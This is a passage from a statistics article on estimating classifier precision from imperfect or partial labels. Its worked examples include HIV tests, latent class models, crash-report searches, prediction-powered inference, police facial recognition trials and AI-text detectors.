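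*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to data from 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve of them, or 5.3 percent, tested positive. A separate validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1 percent and its specificity at 96.9 percent, which gave a corrected prevalence of 2.4 percent with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. These figures imply that about 43 percent of the positive results were correct. However, the specificity estimate comes from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. If none had tested positive, the estimator would have implied that all 12 positive results were correct, and if two had, it would have produced a negative prevalence.

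A negative estimate is at least a useful warning. Unless sampling error explains it, the assumed error rates are wrong for this population. Some analysts replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when it uses a language model to judge whether items in peer reviews are similar. The paper measured the model's specificity on 94 dissimilar pairs and applied it to 65,704 pairs, assuming that the model's error rates were the same throughout.

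For rare targets, it may be better to apply the estimator to a preselected subset than to the whole population. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, which appeared in about one report in a thousand. It applied the correction only to reports picked out by an initial search, of which 78 percent were true matches. This makes the estimate much more stable, but someone has to check a sample of those reports.

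### A detector whose false flags came to light

In *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, Lewis and Torgerson (2012) advise considerable caution with manufacturers' figures because error rates vary between populations. People who need to apply a figure from one population to another can rarely check how inaccurate it is there, because they don't have the true labels.

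Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case where they could recover them. A program had scanned the prices of futures on the S&P 500 share index for economic announcements, and accepted a time window as containing one if the price moved sharply within two minutes. Official calendars show which windows really contained an announcement. The program had run on three sets of candidate windows:

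| Candidate windows | Number | Share with an announcement | Accepted | Accepted and real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting dates | 140 | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays, for jobs figures | 200 | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16, for inflation figures | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18% |

Averaging the precision on the meeting dates and first Fridays would have given an estimate of 95.5 percent for the inflation dates, but the actual precision was 18.3 percent. Huang and colleagues predicted 17.7 percent with the standard precision formula, but they used the true prevalence and sensitivity for those dates, which they knew only from the official calendar. Their result confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that a user without the calendar could have made the same prediction.

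A user without the calendar for the inflation dates could have tried Rogan-Gladen, using error rates from the first Fridays. On those Fridays, the program accepted 111 of 164 windows with an announcement and 11 of 36 without one. Those rates imply a precision of 36 percent on the inflation dates, twice the true figure. Huang and colleagues also calculated from theory that the program should accept 36.1 percent of ordinary windows. Using that rate instead of 11 in 36 lowers the implied precision to 11 percent. Either estimate would have discredited the 95.5 percent figure, but neither is close to the truth. The Federal Reserve dates don't help, because every window there contained an announcement, so the program could not make a false flag.

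The program accepted so many ordinary windows because a coding error made it compare a two-minute price movement with the typical movement over one second. In a simulation where 2 percent of windows contained an event, the faulty version had a precision of 5 percent and a corrected version 88 percent. The size of the failure is therefore specific to this program, and Huang and colleagues studied only one kind of detector and one financial instrument. Their more general point is that users could not see the problem in the list of accepted events, because the false events had passed the same rule as the real ones and so resembled them. The false events also made one measure of the market's reaction look stronger and another look weaker, so users could not safely assume that false flags merely dilute a result.

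### Turning agreement on age and gender into precision

The Rogan-Gladen arithmetic also works on the flags themselves, if a fallible check of each flag is available. *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (Konitzer and Rothschild, 2026) applies it to companies that link people's records to their phones so that advertisers can reach them. Each link is a claim that a phone belongs to a particular person, so it works like a flag, and precision is the share of links that are correct. The companies usually advertise their match rate instead, which is the share of submitted records for which they return a link, correct or not.

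In 2019 and 2020 the survey company PredictWise, with which Konitzer and Rothschild were both associated, had two companies, LiveRamp and Kochava, link phones to American voter records. The phones' users had also given their age and gender in surveys. The survey and the voter record agreed on both gender and age bracket for 21.8 percent of 119 LiveRamp links and for 23.6 percent of the links that Kochava labelled as individual matches.

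A correct link should nearly always agree, but a wrong one can agree by luck. If a is the observed agreement rate, b the rate among wrong links and p the precision, then:

a = p + (1 − p) × b, and so p = (a − b) ÷ (1 − b)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula for a check with a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 1 − b. Konitzer and Rothschild took b to be 10 percent because there were five age brackets and two genders. This gives a precision of about 15 percent for Kochava's individual matches and 13 percent for LiveRamp.

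The figures depend on b, the rate at which wrong links agree, which is uncertain. When the company has linked a phone to someone else in the owner's household, the two people may be a husband and wife, who often share an age bracket but not a gender, or two adult brothers, who may share both. If b were 23.6 percent, the Kochava data would be compatible with no correct links. Errors in the records would instead make the estimate of precision too low. If 10 percent of correct links disagreed because of a mistake in the survey or voter file, the estimate for Kochava would rise to 17 percent.

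The evidence that precision was low is much stronger than the evidence for either point estimate. Even if wrong links never agreed by chance, precision could not exceed 23.6 percent with error-free records, or 26 percent with the 10 percent error rate. For most of Kochava's individual links to be right, more than half of the correct ones would have to disagree on age bracket or gender, which is hard to believe. The LiveRamp sample is small and contains only phones that happened to be in the survey archive. Neither result describes the companies' current products.

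High agreement would have been less informative. An agreement rate of 90 percent implies a precision of 89 percent if wrong links agree 10 percent of the time, but only 50 percent if they agree 80 percent of the time. A crude check like this one can therefore rule out high precision more easily than establish it.

### Latent class models

The Rogan-Gladen estimator requires error rates as inputs. Researchers can try to estimate these with latent class models, which use how often several imperfect tests agree when applied to the same people. The "latent class" is each person's true status, which nobody observes. The software searches for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that best reproduce the observed pattern of results.

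Estimating precision without a trustworthy label requires at least as many independent numbers from the data as there are unknowns. Two tests give four patterns of results: both positive, only the first positive, only the second positive, or both negative. The shares of the four patterns must add up to 100 percent, so they provide only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns, the prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity of each test, so many different combinations of values would fit the data equally well.

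| Design | Unknowns | Independent observed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One test, one population | 3 | 1 |
| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |

Hui and Walter proposed the design with two populations in 1980. The second population adds one unknown, its own prevalence, and three observed numbers. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out what the method assumes. The prevalences must differ, the tests must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, and the tests must be conditionally independent. This last condition means that, among people with the same true status, the result of one test gives no information about the result of the other. The chance that both tests are positive is then:

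Se₁ × Se₂ × prevalence + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − prevalence)

If the two prevalences are equal, the second population only repeats the numbers from the first. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can also perform very poorly when the prevalences are similar. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* explains that even with enough numbers there are usually two mirror-image solutions, one of which swaps cases and non-cases. Analysts can normally discard the implausible solution, but conditional independence is a much harder problem.

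### Tests that share their mistakes

Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 10,000 are true cases. Classifiers A and B each have a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, so each flags 800 cases and 900 non-cases. A third test, C, has the same sensitivity and specificity, and its errors are independent of theirs. An analyst fits the standard latent class model to the results of all three.

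| | A and B make independent mistakes | A and B share most mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged by both A and B | 640 | 760 |
| Non-cases flagged by both A and B | 90 | 720 |
| Share of A's flags that B also makes | 43% | 87% |
| True precision of A | 47% | 47% |
| Precision of A according to the model | 47% | 91% |

A is no more accurate in the right-hand column than in the left, but its flags agree with B's far more often, and the model attributes all agreement to accuracy. The model also estimates C's sensitivity at 46 percent, when the true figure is 80. C is the only test whose mistakes are independent, yet it looks worst because it disagrees with A and B, which tend to make the same mistakes.

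The analyst would get no warning of this, because with three tests the model's seven unknowns can match the seven observed numbers exactly, even when the model is wrong. Shared errors are likely when two classifiers learned from the same training data, or when a human reviewer reads the same file that the classifier scored. For two readers who wrongly accept 10 and 5 percent of false claims, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) puts the share of false claims that both accept at 0.5 percent if their errors are independent, and up to 5 percent if they are shared.

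Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, demonstrated the problem on three hearing tests given to 666 subjects whose hearing status was known from a gold standard. A latent class model fitted without the gold standard estimated the prevalence of impairment at 54 percent, when it was 42 percent. The model also gave anyone with at least two positive tests a 78 percent or higher probability of impairment. The error rates that Pepe and Janes report for that two-out-of-three rule imply that only about 55 percent of those people were impaired.

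With more tests, analysts can detect some dependence, but they can't reliably tell which tests are dependent. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) argued that estimates depend on the kind of dependence the analyst assumes, and that the data can seldom show which kind is correct. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, of which only tests 1 and 2 were dependent. The usual diagnostic checks identified that pair 10 to 12 percent of the time, but flagged tests 3 and 4, which were independent, 50 to 65 percent of the time. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the dependent tests by 9 percentage points, and sometimes by as much as 40.

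Defenders of latent class models can reply that the usual alternative also makes a strong assumption by treating an imperfect reference standard as perfect. *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Lu, Platt and Dendukuri, 2025) simulated studies in which a test's true accuracy was unrelated to prevalence. When the reference standard was imperfect, measured sensitivity still rose steeply with measured prevalence, and a latent class model removed this false pattern. Imperfect reference standards may therefore explain some of the reported variation of accuracy with prevalence.

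The other reply is to model the dependence. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that specifying the right pairs of dependent tests reduced bias substantially but did not always remove it. In simulations based on childhood tuberculosis tests with 2,000 patients, the model still overestimated the sensitivity of one test by 7 to 13 points on average. When they allowed for dependence everywhere instead of specifying the pairs, the software failed to reach a stable answer for 22 percent of datasets in the most complex setting. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) also note in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that adding dependence terms can leave a model with more unknowns than the data can determine.

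The pairs therefore have to come from knowledge of how the tests work, as Janes and Pepe (2007) concluded in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*. That is feasible for two blood tests that detect the same antibody, but probably harder for two neural networks, whose shared weaknesses even their developers may not know. The most promising remedy is to get some true labels. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd later found that gold-standard results for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

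### Confirmed positives and unlabelled cases

Some organisations have a list of confirmed cases but no confirmed non-cases. A bank knows of frauds that customers reported, while the remaining payments are a mixture of honest ones and undiscovered frauds. Researchers call this positive-unlabelled data. The confirmed cases can show how many true cases the classifier catches, but precision also depends on how many true cases are hidden among the unlabelled:

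precision = prevalence among the unlabelled × share of confirmed positives flagged ÷ share of unlabelled cases flagged

Suppose the classifier in the million-person example flags 180 of 200 confirmed cases, or 90 percent, and 1.445 percent of everyone else. Its estimated precision is 16 percent if prevalence is 0.25 percent, 31 percent if prevalence is 0.5 percent, and 62 percent if prevalence is 1 percent. The estimate is directly proportional to prevalence, which the analyst has to get from an outside source.

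*Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction* (2026) applies this formula to a model that predicts which materials chemists can make. It takes a prevalence of 8.1 percent from earlier work and sets the threshold so that the model flags about the same share of the unlabelled materials. The prevalence and the flagged share then cancel, so the estimated precision is almost identical to the share of known positives that the model flags. This estimate is reasonable for ranking models, but its absolute value depends on the assumed prevalence. If the true prevalence were half of 8.1 percent, the estimate would be twice the true precision.

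An analyst cannot estimate prevalence from the data without further assumptions. If doctors have confirmed 1,000 cases in a population of a million, the condition may affect only those 1,000 people, or it may affect 10,000, with 9,000 of them undiagnosed. *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) shows that an analyst can sometimes estimate how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, even when neither prevalence can be recovered. The method assumes that no diagnosis is false, that every true case within a group is equally likely to be diagnosed, and that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition regardless of group. Under those assumptions, an analyst could also compare a classifier's precision between the groups without knowing its precision in either.

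How the confirmed cases came to light also matters. If customers mostly report large, obvious frauds, the classifier may flag 90 percent of the reported frauds but only 60 percent of all frauds. At a prevalence of 0.5 percent, the true precision would then be 21 percent rather than 31 percent.

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) studies this problem in medical records, using a laboratory assay to find cases that doctors had not recorded. Suppose 2 percent of patients in each of two clinics have a recorded diagnosis. If the first clinic records half of its true cases, about 2 percent of its unrecorded patients have the disease. If the second records a tenth, about 18 percent do. A classifier trained to predict recorded diagnoses could give patients in both clinics the same score, even though a flag on an unrecorded patient would be nine times as likely to be correct in the second.

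### Estimates from unlabelled data alone

Developers often want to know how a model is performing on new data before any labels arrive. One approach uses the model's own scores. If they are calibrated, so that 30 percent of people with a score of 0.3 are true cases, precision is the average score among the people flagged. Another approach uses older labelled data and gives more weight to the cases that resemble the new population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the assumption common to such methods, that the mix of cases may change but the chance that a case with given features is positive does not.

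This can work tolerably well. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports a method that uses the distribution of labels in the training data as its reference point, and its estimates of the error rate were mostly within ten percentage points of the truth. That may be accurate enough to notice that a radar detector has deteriorated, but it is of little use for rare targets. The classifier in the million-person example has an overall error rate of about 1 percent whether its precision is 31 percent or 10 percent, so an estimate that can be off by ten percentage points cannot distinguish the two.

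If the chance that a case with given features is positive may have changed since the labelled data were collected, no amount of unlabelled data can determine a classifier's precision. Suppose two cities have identical records, and so the same scores and the same 14,450 flags, but 4,500 of the flags are right in one city and 1,445 in the other. Any method that uses only the records must give the same estimate for both cities, so it must be wrong about at least one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a result of this kind for methods that attach a set of possible labels to each case. Guarantees are still possible if one can justify an assumption that connects the old data to the new.

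Agreement between models doesn't overcome this limit. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two families of leading language models on financial questions and found cases where a model gave the same wrong answer to every rewording of a question. A method that treats consistency as a sign of correctness would rate those answers as highly reliable.

Some developers save effort by labelling only the cases on which two classifiers disagree. This is enough to tell which has the higher overall accuracy, because the cases on which they agree affect both equally, but it is not enough to tell which has the higher precision. Suppose classifiers A and B both flag the same 100 people. A also flags 100 others, of whom 60 are true cases, and B flags 10 others, of whom 7 are true cases. If 90 of the 100 shared flags are correct, B has the higher precision, at 88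 percent against A's 75. If only 10 are correct, A has the higher precision, at 35 percent against B's 15. In *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) show the same for the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, and compute when the unlabelled agreements could change which classifier scores higher.

*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that estimating a model's inaccuracy takes a minimum number of labelled examples, however many unlabelled ones are available. It also shows that fresh random labelled examples are sufficient, and that the number needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels. Estimating precision requires labels for flagged cases, and the number needed does not depend on the size of the screened population.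 Labelling 400 randomly chosen flags would estimate precision to within about five percentage points, provided that someone can determine the true label of each.

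## Planned checks: random samples, known cases and blinded reviewers

A random sample of flags avoids most of the problems with missing labels, because chance decides which cases people check. Evaluators can also add cases whose correct answers they already know. Police, for example, have tested facial recognition by putting volunteers in crowds for the system to find. Evaluators can also control whether reviewers see the machine's answer, since people who have seen an answer tend to agree with it.

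### Sampling flagged and unflagged cases separately

Estimating precision requires only a random sample of flagged people. To estimate sensitivity, an evaluator also has to look for missed cases among unflagged people. A simple random sample of everyone is inefficient for both purposes. In the million-person example, 1,000 people picked at random would include only about 14 flags and 5 true cases.

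Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, here the flagged and the unflagged, and draws a separate random sample from each. Because the evaluator sets the size of each sample, they know every person's chance of selection and do not have to estimate it for inverse probability weighting.

Evaluators often sample equal numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, and some then analyse the result as if it were a representative sample of the population. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 1,100 patients, of whom an algorithm flags 100. Reviewers check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients, and find the disease in 49 of the flagged patients and 3 of the unflagged ones.

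| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Detected cases | 49 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 3 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 62% |
| Specificity | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 98% | 98% |
| Prevalence | 52% | 14% |

Each checked flag represents 2 patients and each checked non-flag represents 20, so the 3 missed cases count as 60. Precision is again unaffected. In simulations by Bhasin and colleagues, the error in unweighted sensitivity grew as the disease became rarer. Their paper gives the true prevalence in this example as 9.1 percent, but that is the share of patients flagged.

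Weighting removes the bias, but splitting the checks equally between flagged and unflagged people can still make the sensitivity estimate useless when cases are rare. If the evaluator in the million-person example checks 500 of each, every unflagged person checked represents 1,971 others. The true sensitivity is 90 percent, but about three times in four the 500 unflagged people will include no missed case, and the estimate will be 100 percent. If they include one, it will be about 70 percent.

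### How many checks are enough

Suppose an evaluator picks flags at random and every one proves correct. If the true precision were only 90 percent, the chance of 29 correct flags in a row would be 0.9 to the power of 29, or 4.7 percent. Because this is below 5 percent, 29 confirmed flags out of 29 show with 95 percent confidence that precision is above 90 percent. With 28 flags the chance would be 5.2 percent, which is just too high. Higher targets and wrong flags both increase the number required:

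| Precision to be shown | Flags needed if none is wrong | If one is wrong | If two are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These are the smallest samples that can succeed, and a good system will often fail with them. If the true precision is 95 percent, all 29 flags will be right only 23 percent of the time. A developer who expects some errors should use a larger sample, with its size and the permitted number of errors set beforehand. If the true precision is exactly 90 percent, someone who keeps drawing new samples of 29 will get a perfect one after about 21 attempts, on average.

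The flags must be a random sample of all the flags that the claim covers. Twenty-nine confirmed flags from one city are no evidence of the classifier's precision in another. The evaluator also needs an answer for every flag in the sample. If the files for three flags are missing and the evaluator replaces them with three flags that are easier to check, the check is selective again.

A random check of unflagged people can find no missed cases even when many exist. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 unflagged people at random and find no true case. If about 1 in 1,000 unflagged people were a missed case, the chance of this result would be 5 percent, so the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked. Among 985,550 unflagged people, a rate at that limit would mean about 1,000 missed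 cases. If the classifier correctly flagged 4,500 people, its sensitivity could therefore be as low as 82 percent.

The population in the example has 500 missed cases, but a sample of 3,000 unflagged people would include none of them about 22 percent of the time. To show that there are fewer than 100 missed cases, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 unflagged people and find none. When the target is rare, establishing high precision therefore takes far fewer reviews than establishing high sensitivity.

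### A design for health records

To check algorithms that search health records, Tang and colleagues propose that clinicians read the records of every flagged patient, because there are usually few of them, and of a random sample of the rest. The Begg-Greenes formula then gives an estimate of sensitivity, and its missing-at-random assumption holds because the unflagged patients are sampled at random.

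Precision for that group of patients has no sampling error, since clinicians have read every flagged record. To choose the size of the random sample in advance, the evaluator uses the algorithm's risk scores to guess how many cases it misses, calculates the expected margin of error for several sample sizes, and picks the smallest size that gives an acceptable margin. The scores affect only this planning, so a poor guess can make the margin of error larger than expected but does not bias the estimate.

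Tang and colleagues tested the design in 162 simulated scenarios, each with cohorts of 3,000 patients. Analysing the reviewed patients without weights overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average and understated specificity by 38. The weighted estimates had almost no bias, and their 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. The intervals for sensitivity were wide, about 11 points either side, even with 150 to 400 reviews of unflagged patients.

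Tang and colleagues then used real records from Duke University's health system, where an algorithm called RECUR flags patients whose breast cancer may have returned. Reviewers had read all 3,336 eligible charts, so estimates could be compared with the true values. Of 2,503 patients with usable three-year outcomes, 108 had a recurrence. The algorithm's true sensitivity was 63 percent and its precision was 50 percent. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of 125 unflagged patients, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting sensitivity estimates ran from 45 to 87 percent. Each sample contained about two missed cases on average, and each missed case counted as 19 patients in the estimate.

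A more elaborate version of the design uses a pilot sample to decide which risk groups should get more of the remaining checks. In simulations with a strong risk signal, the average gain was about 4 percent at best, and there was no consistent gain at Duke, so the simple version is probably enough for most evaluators.

The Duke figures also show the value of checking precision locally. The algorithm's precision was 87 percent at the same threshold in its original outside validation. The original study followed patients for varying lengths of time, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone at Duke who relied on the published figure would have expected about one flag in eight to be wrong, when about half were.

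### Half a million crash reports, read mostly by a model

*Counting the Uncounted*, a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, sampled far more unflagged cases than any team of people could read. It started with 5,018,079 Texas reports from 2017 to 2025. A keyword search picked out 6,840, and a classification model called Jev classified 5,333 of those as describing a pregnant person involved in the crash. The model was needed because reports matched only by everyday phrases such as "expecting" were nearly all irrelevant. Typically, a driver had been expecting traffic to stop.

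To estimate how many reports the search had missed, the researchers drew 499,306 reports at random from those without a keyword. The model classified 45 of them as positive. People then read 42 of the 45 and confirmed 14. Based on the model's positives alone, the estimate would have been about 450 missed reports statewide. The human check lowered it to 148, which means that the search had found about 97 percent of the relevant reports.

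The sample of half a million therefore consists of machine judgements. Human readers could correct the model's false positives because there were only a few dozen, but the estimate also assumes that the model missed no pregnancies among the rest. To test this assumption, the researchers had people read every report to which the model gave a probability of at least 10 percent and samples of lower-scoring reports, 1,446 reports in total. The readers found no more pregnancies but could not settle one report. For the 1,883 reports on which the model's output showed any uncertainty, the researchers calculated an upper limit equivalent to about 133 more missed reports statewide.

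That limit does not cover the other 497,000 reports, which had the model's lowest score. People had read only about 600 of these. By the rule of three, finding no missed reports in 600 would, on its own, allow for about 25,000 across Texas. That number is implausible because few officers would describe a pregnancy without using any of the search terms. But this judgment is based on knowledge of how officers write and how the model behaves, and the random sample adds little support.

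The evidence for precision is stronger and comes from human coders who did not know the model's scores. They reviewed a random sample of 300 reports that the model had classed as involving a pregnant driver. They could reach a decision on 299, and all 299 described a pregnancy. This happens to be the number needed to show precision above 99 percent, though only for reports about drivers.

All these figures concern only what officers wrote down. Based on birth statistics, the researchers estimated that the reports mention only about 3 percent of the pregnant drivers expected in crashes. Even a perfect reading of every report would miss the rest, so this reference standard is good for checking a text classifier but very poor for counting pregnancies.

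### Combining a small checked sample with machine labels

A model that can read everything but makes mistakes is still useful if people check a random sample of its work. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023), uses the machine's labels for every case and the human labels to correct them. For precision the estimate is:

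share of all flags that the machine accepts + average of (human label − machine label) in the checked sample

The expert and model labels are each 1 for a flag judged correct and 0 for one judged wrong. Suppose a language model reviews all 14,450 flags in the million-person example and accepts 34.9 percent of them. Experts then check a random 400 flags and accept 125. The model accepted 140 of the same 400, because it wrongly accepted 28 and wrongly rejected 13. The average difference, expert label minus model label, is −15 ÷ 400, or −3.75 percentage points. Adding this to the model's 34.9 percent gives a corrected estimate of 31.2 percent.

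The experts' 400 labels alone would have given almost the same estimate, 31.3 percent, but with a margin of error of plus or minus 4.5 points. Adding the model's labels reduces the margin to 3.1 points, which would have taken about 850 expert checks without the model. The margin shrinks because the experts' labels are needed only to estimate how often the experts disagree with the model, and this disagreement varies less from flag to flag than whether the flag is right.

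The estimate is valid no matter how bad the model is, as long as the 400 are a random sample and the expert labels are correct. But a bad model can widen the margin. If it accepted flags by tossing a coin, the margin would be 6.7 points, which is wider than if we ignored the model. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) removes this problem by multiplying the model's contribution by a factor estimated from the data. This factor shrinks towards zero when the model's labels are uninformative.

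None of this makes a machine label a reference standard. If the experts checked no flags, the estimate would be 34.9 percent and its error would be unknown.

### Volunteers in a crowd

Known cases let an evaluator test a system without having to determine anyone's status afterwards. Results on known positives estimate the system's sensitivity, and results on known negatives estimate its specificity. As in any case-control sample, the proportion of flags that are correct in the test does not estimate precision in the field.

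The UK's National Physical Laboratory used both in a test of live facial recognition, which compares faces on a street camera with a police watchlist. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how 405 extras from acting agencies and police cadets walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff during five real deployments in 2022. Staff scanned each person's barcode after every pass. This produced about 4,000 passes by people whose identities were known, mixed into crowds of around 132,000.

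The laboratory later replayed the footage through the police's software, made by NEC, using two watchlists that each contained about 178,000 police custody photographs. One list also included the volunteers' photographs, so the volunteers served as known positives, and the software recognised them on 89 percent of passes. The other list left those photographs out, so the volunteers served as known negatives, and 12 of the 4,000 passes, or 0.3 percent, set off a false alert.

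Even these negatives needed checking, because a few volunteers might already have had a custody photograph in the police collection, and a correct match would then have counted as an error. The laboratory investigated six suspiciously strong matches and removed four people from the collection.

The published false alert rate is 1 in 6,000, much lower than 12 in 4,000. Mansfield calculated it by scaling the rate for a watchlist of 178,000 photographs down to a more realistic 10,000, assuming that false alerts fall in proportion. This is reasonable when false alerts are rare, but nobody observed the rate of 1 in 6,000. The 89 percent figure was also measured after the laboratory had adjusted the face-detection settings on the same footage, and it was 85 percent before the final adjustment.

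The laboratory had 132,000 other people on film but disregarded every match between them and the watchlist, because no ground truth was available. So the test could not measure precision, which depends on how many wanted people walk past. Suppose 30,000 people pass the camera, with the published error rates and a watchlist of 10,000:

| Watchlisted people who pass | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
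|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5 | 5 | 90% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 15% |

The same software would have a precision of zero if a police force used it on a busy street where no wanted person ever went. Police records of real deployments can partly fill this gap, but they have problems of their own.

### How far a result from known cases carries over

In 2026 the laboratory replayed the same footage through the software Essex Police uses, which is made by another company, Corsight. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that, at a threshold of 55, the software recognised volunteers on 89 percent of passes and had a false alert rate of 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000.

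That second rate is based on seven false alerts, all caused by three people. Someone who resembles a person on the watchlist tends to set off an alert on every pass, so 4,000 passes by about 400 people are much weaker evidence than single passes by 4,000 people. Given the report's standard error, which accounts for this, the true rate could be as high as roughly 1 in 2,300.

The small numbers matter even more for comparisons between groups. At the threshold of 55, all seven alerts involved Asian or Black volunteers, but the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups and noted that there were too few alerts to reveal one. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts and the difference was significant. With the full watchlist, the rate was 2.7 percent for Black women and zero for white volunteers. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) cites the result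 at 55 as reassurance about fairness. That result is better described as a lack of evidence either way, although the higher threshold did reduce the number of people wrongly matched.

Sensitivity may not carry over well either. Essex Police also commissioned a University of Cambridge test in which 188 actors walked past cameras, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that the software identified just over half of the people on the watchlist at the same threshold of 55, compared with 89 percent in the laboratory's test.

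Part of the gap may come from the photographs, because the laboratory's watchlist used custody-style portraits taken on the same day as the walks, whereas police often have only an old picture of a wanted person. The laboratory also told volunteers not to look down at their phones. Crowding matters too, and on the busiest day of the NEC test the software recognised volunteers shorter than 170 centimetres on only 77 percent of passes, compared with 91 percent for taller ones. If sensitivity fell from 89 to 50 percent, precision in the middle row of the table would fall from 47 to 33 percent.

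A threshold is even harder to carry over from one product to another than an error rate. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports a campaign group's complaint that Essex Police had promised to use a threshold of "0.6 or above", a figure that came from the test of NEC's software. Corsight's and NEC's products compute their scores differently, so the same threshold would not give the same error rate on both.

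### Old essays as known negatives

Software that detects AI-written text can be tested on an unusually large supply of known negatives. Essays written before chatbots existed cannot be chatbot-written, so any flag on them is false. Turnitin, which sells such a detector to universities, reported in 2023 that it had run the detector on 800,000 academic papers written before the release of ChatGPT, to check its claim that the detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of human-written documents.

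With 800,000 papers, sampling error is negligible, but it is uncertain whether those papers resemble the ones teachers will submit. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, all written by people. The detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent on average, and 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 12 percent.

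The detectors were partly measuring how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and found near-perfect accuracy and no disadvantage for non-native writers. Schnell concludes that the results need not conflict, because a validation result applies to a detector only on the kind of writing used to test it. The detectors of 2023 are now out of date, but the lesson about sampling still applies. A specificity of 99 percent across all old papers can hide a much lower specificity for one group of students.

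Old essays can't show what share of today's flags are right, because nobody knows how many of today's essays a machine wrote. They can give a lower limit, however, if the detector's flag rate on current essays is available:

precision ≥ 1 − (share of known negatives flagged ÷ share of current essays flagged)

If the detector flags 1 percent of old essays and 6 percent of this year's, false flags can make up at most 1 of those 6 percentage points, so at least 83 percent of this year's flags are right. The flag rate takes the place of the unknown prevalence, as in the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The argument fails if honest writing has changed. If spelling tools and new habits have raised the false flag rate on this year's honest essays to 3 percent, the lower limit drops to 50 percent. If the detector flags 1 percent of both old and current essays, a teacher has no evidence from these rates that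 any flag is right.

Known positives are also easy to make, since anyone can ask a chatbot for an essay. They are less convincing test cases, though, because researchers may not edit the essays as a student trying to avoid detection would.

### What reviewers do when they have seen the answer

Someone has to judge whether each flag is right, except where identity is certain, as with the barcodes. Reviewers often see the classifier's answer first, and experiments show that this can have a large effect on their judgments.

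Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. After ten practice cases with correct suggestions, the suggestion was wrong for 12 of the next 40. The radiologists gave the correct grade this often:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
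| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The task used a scale with several grades, and neighbouring grades are easy to confuse, so the effect might be smaller for a yes-or-no question.

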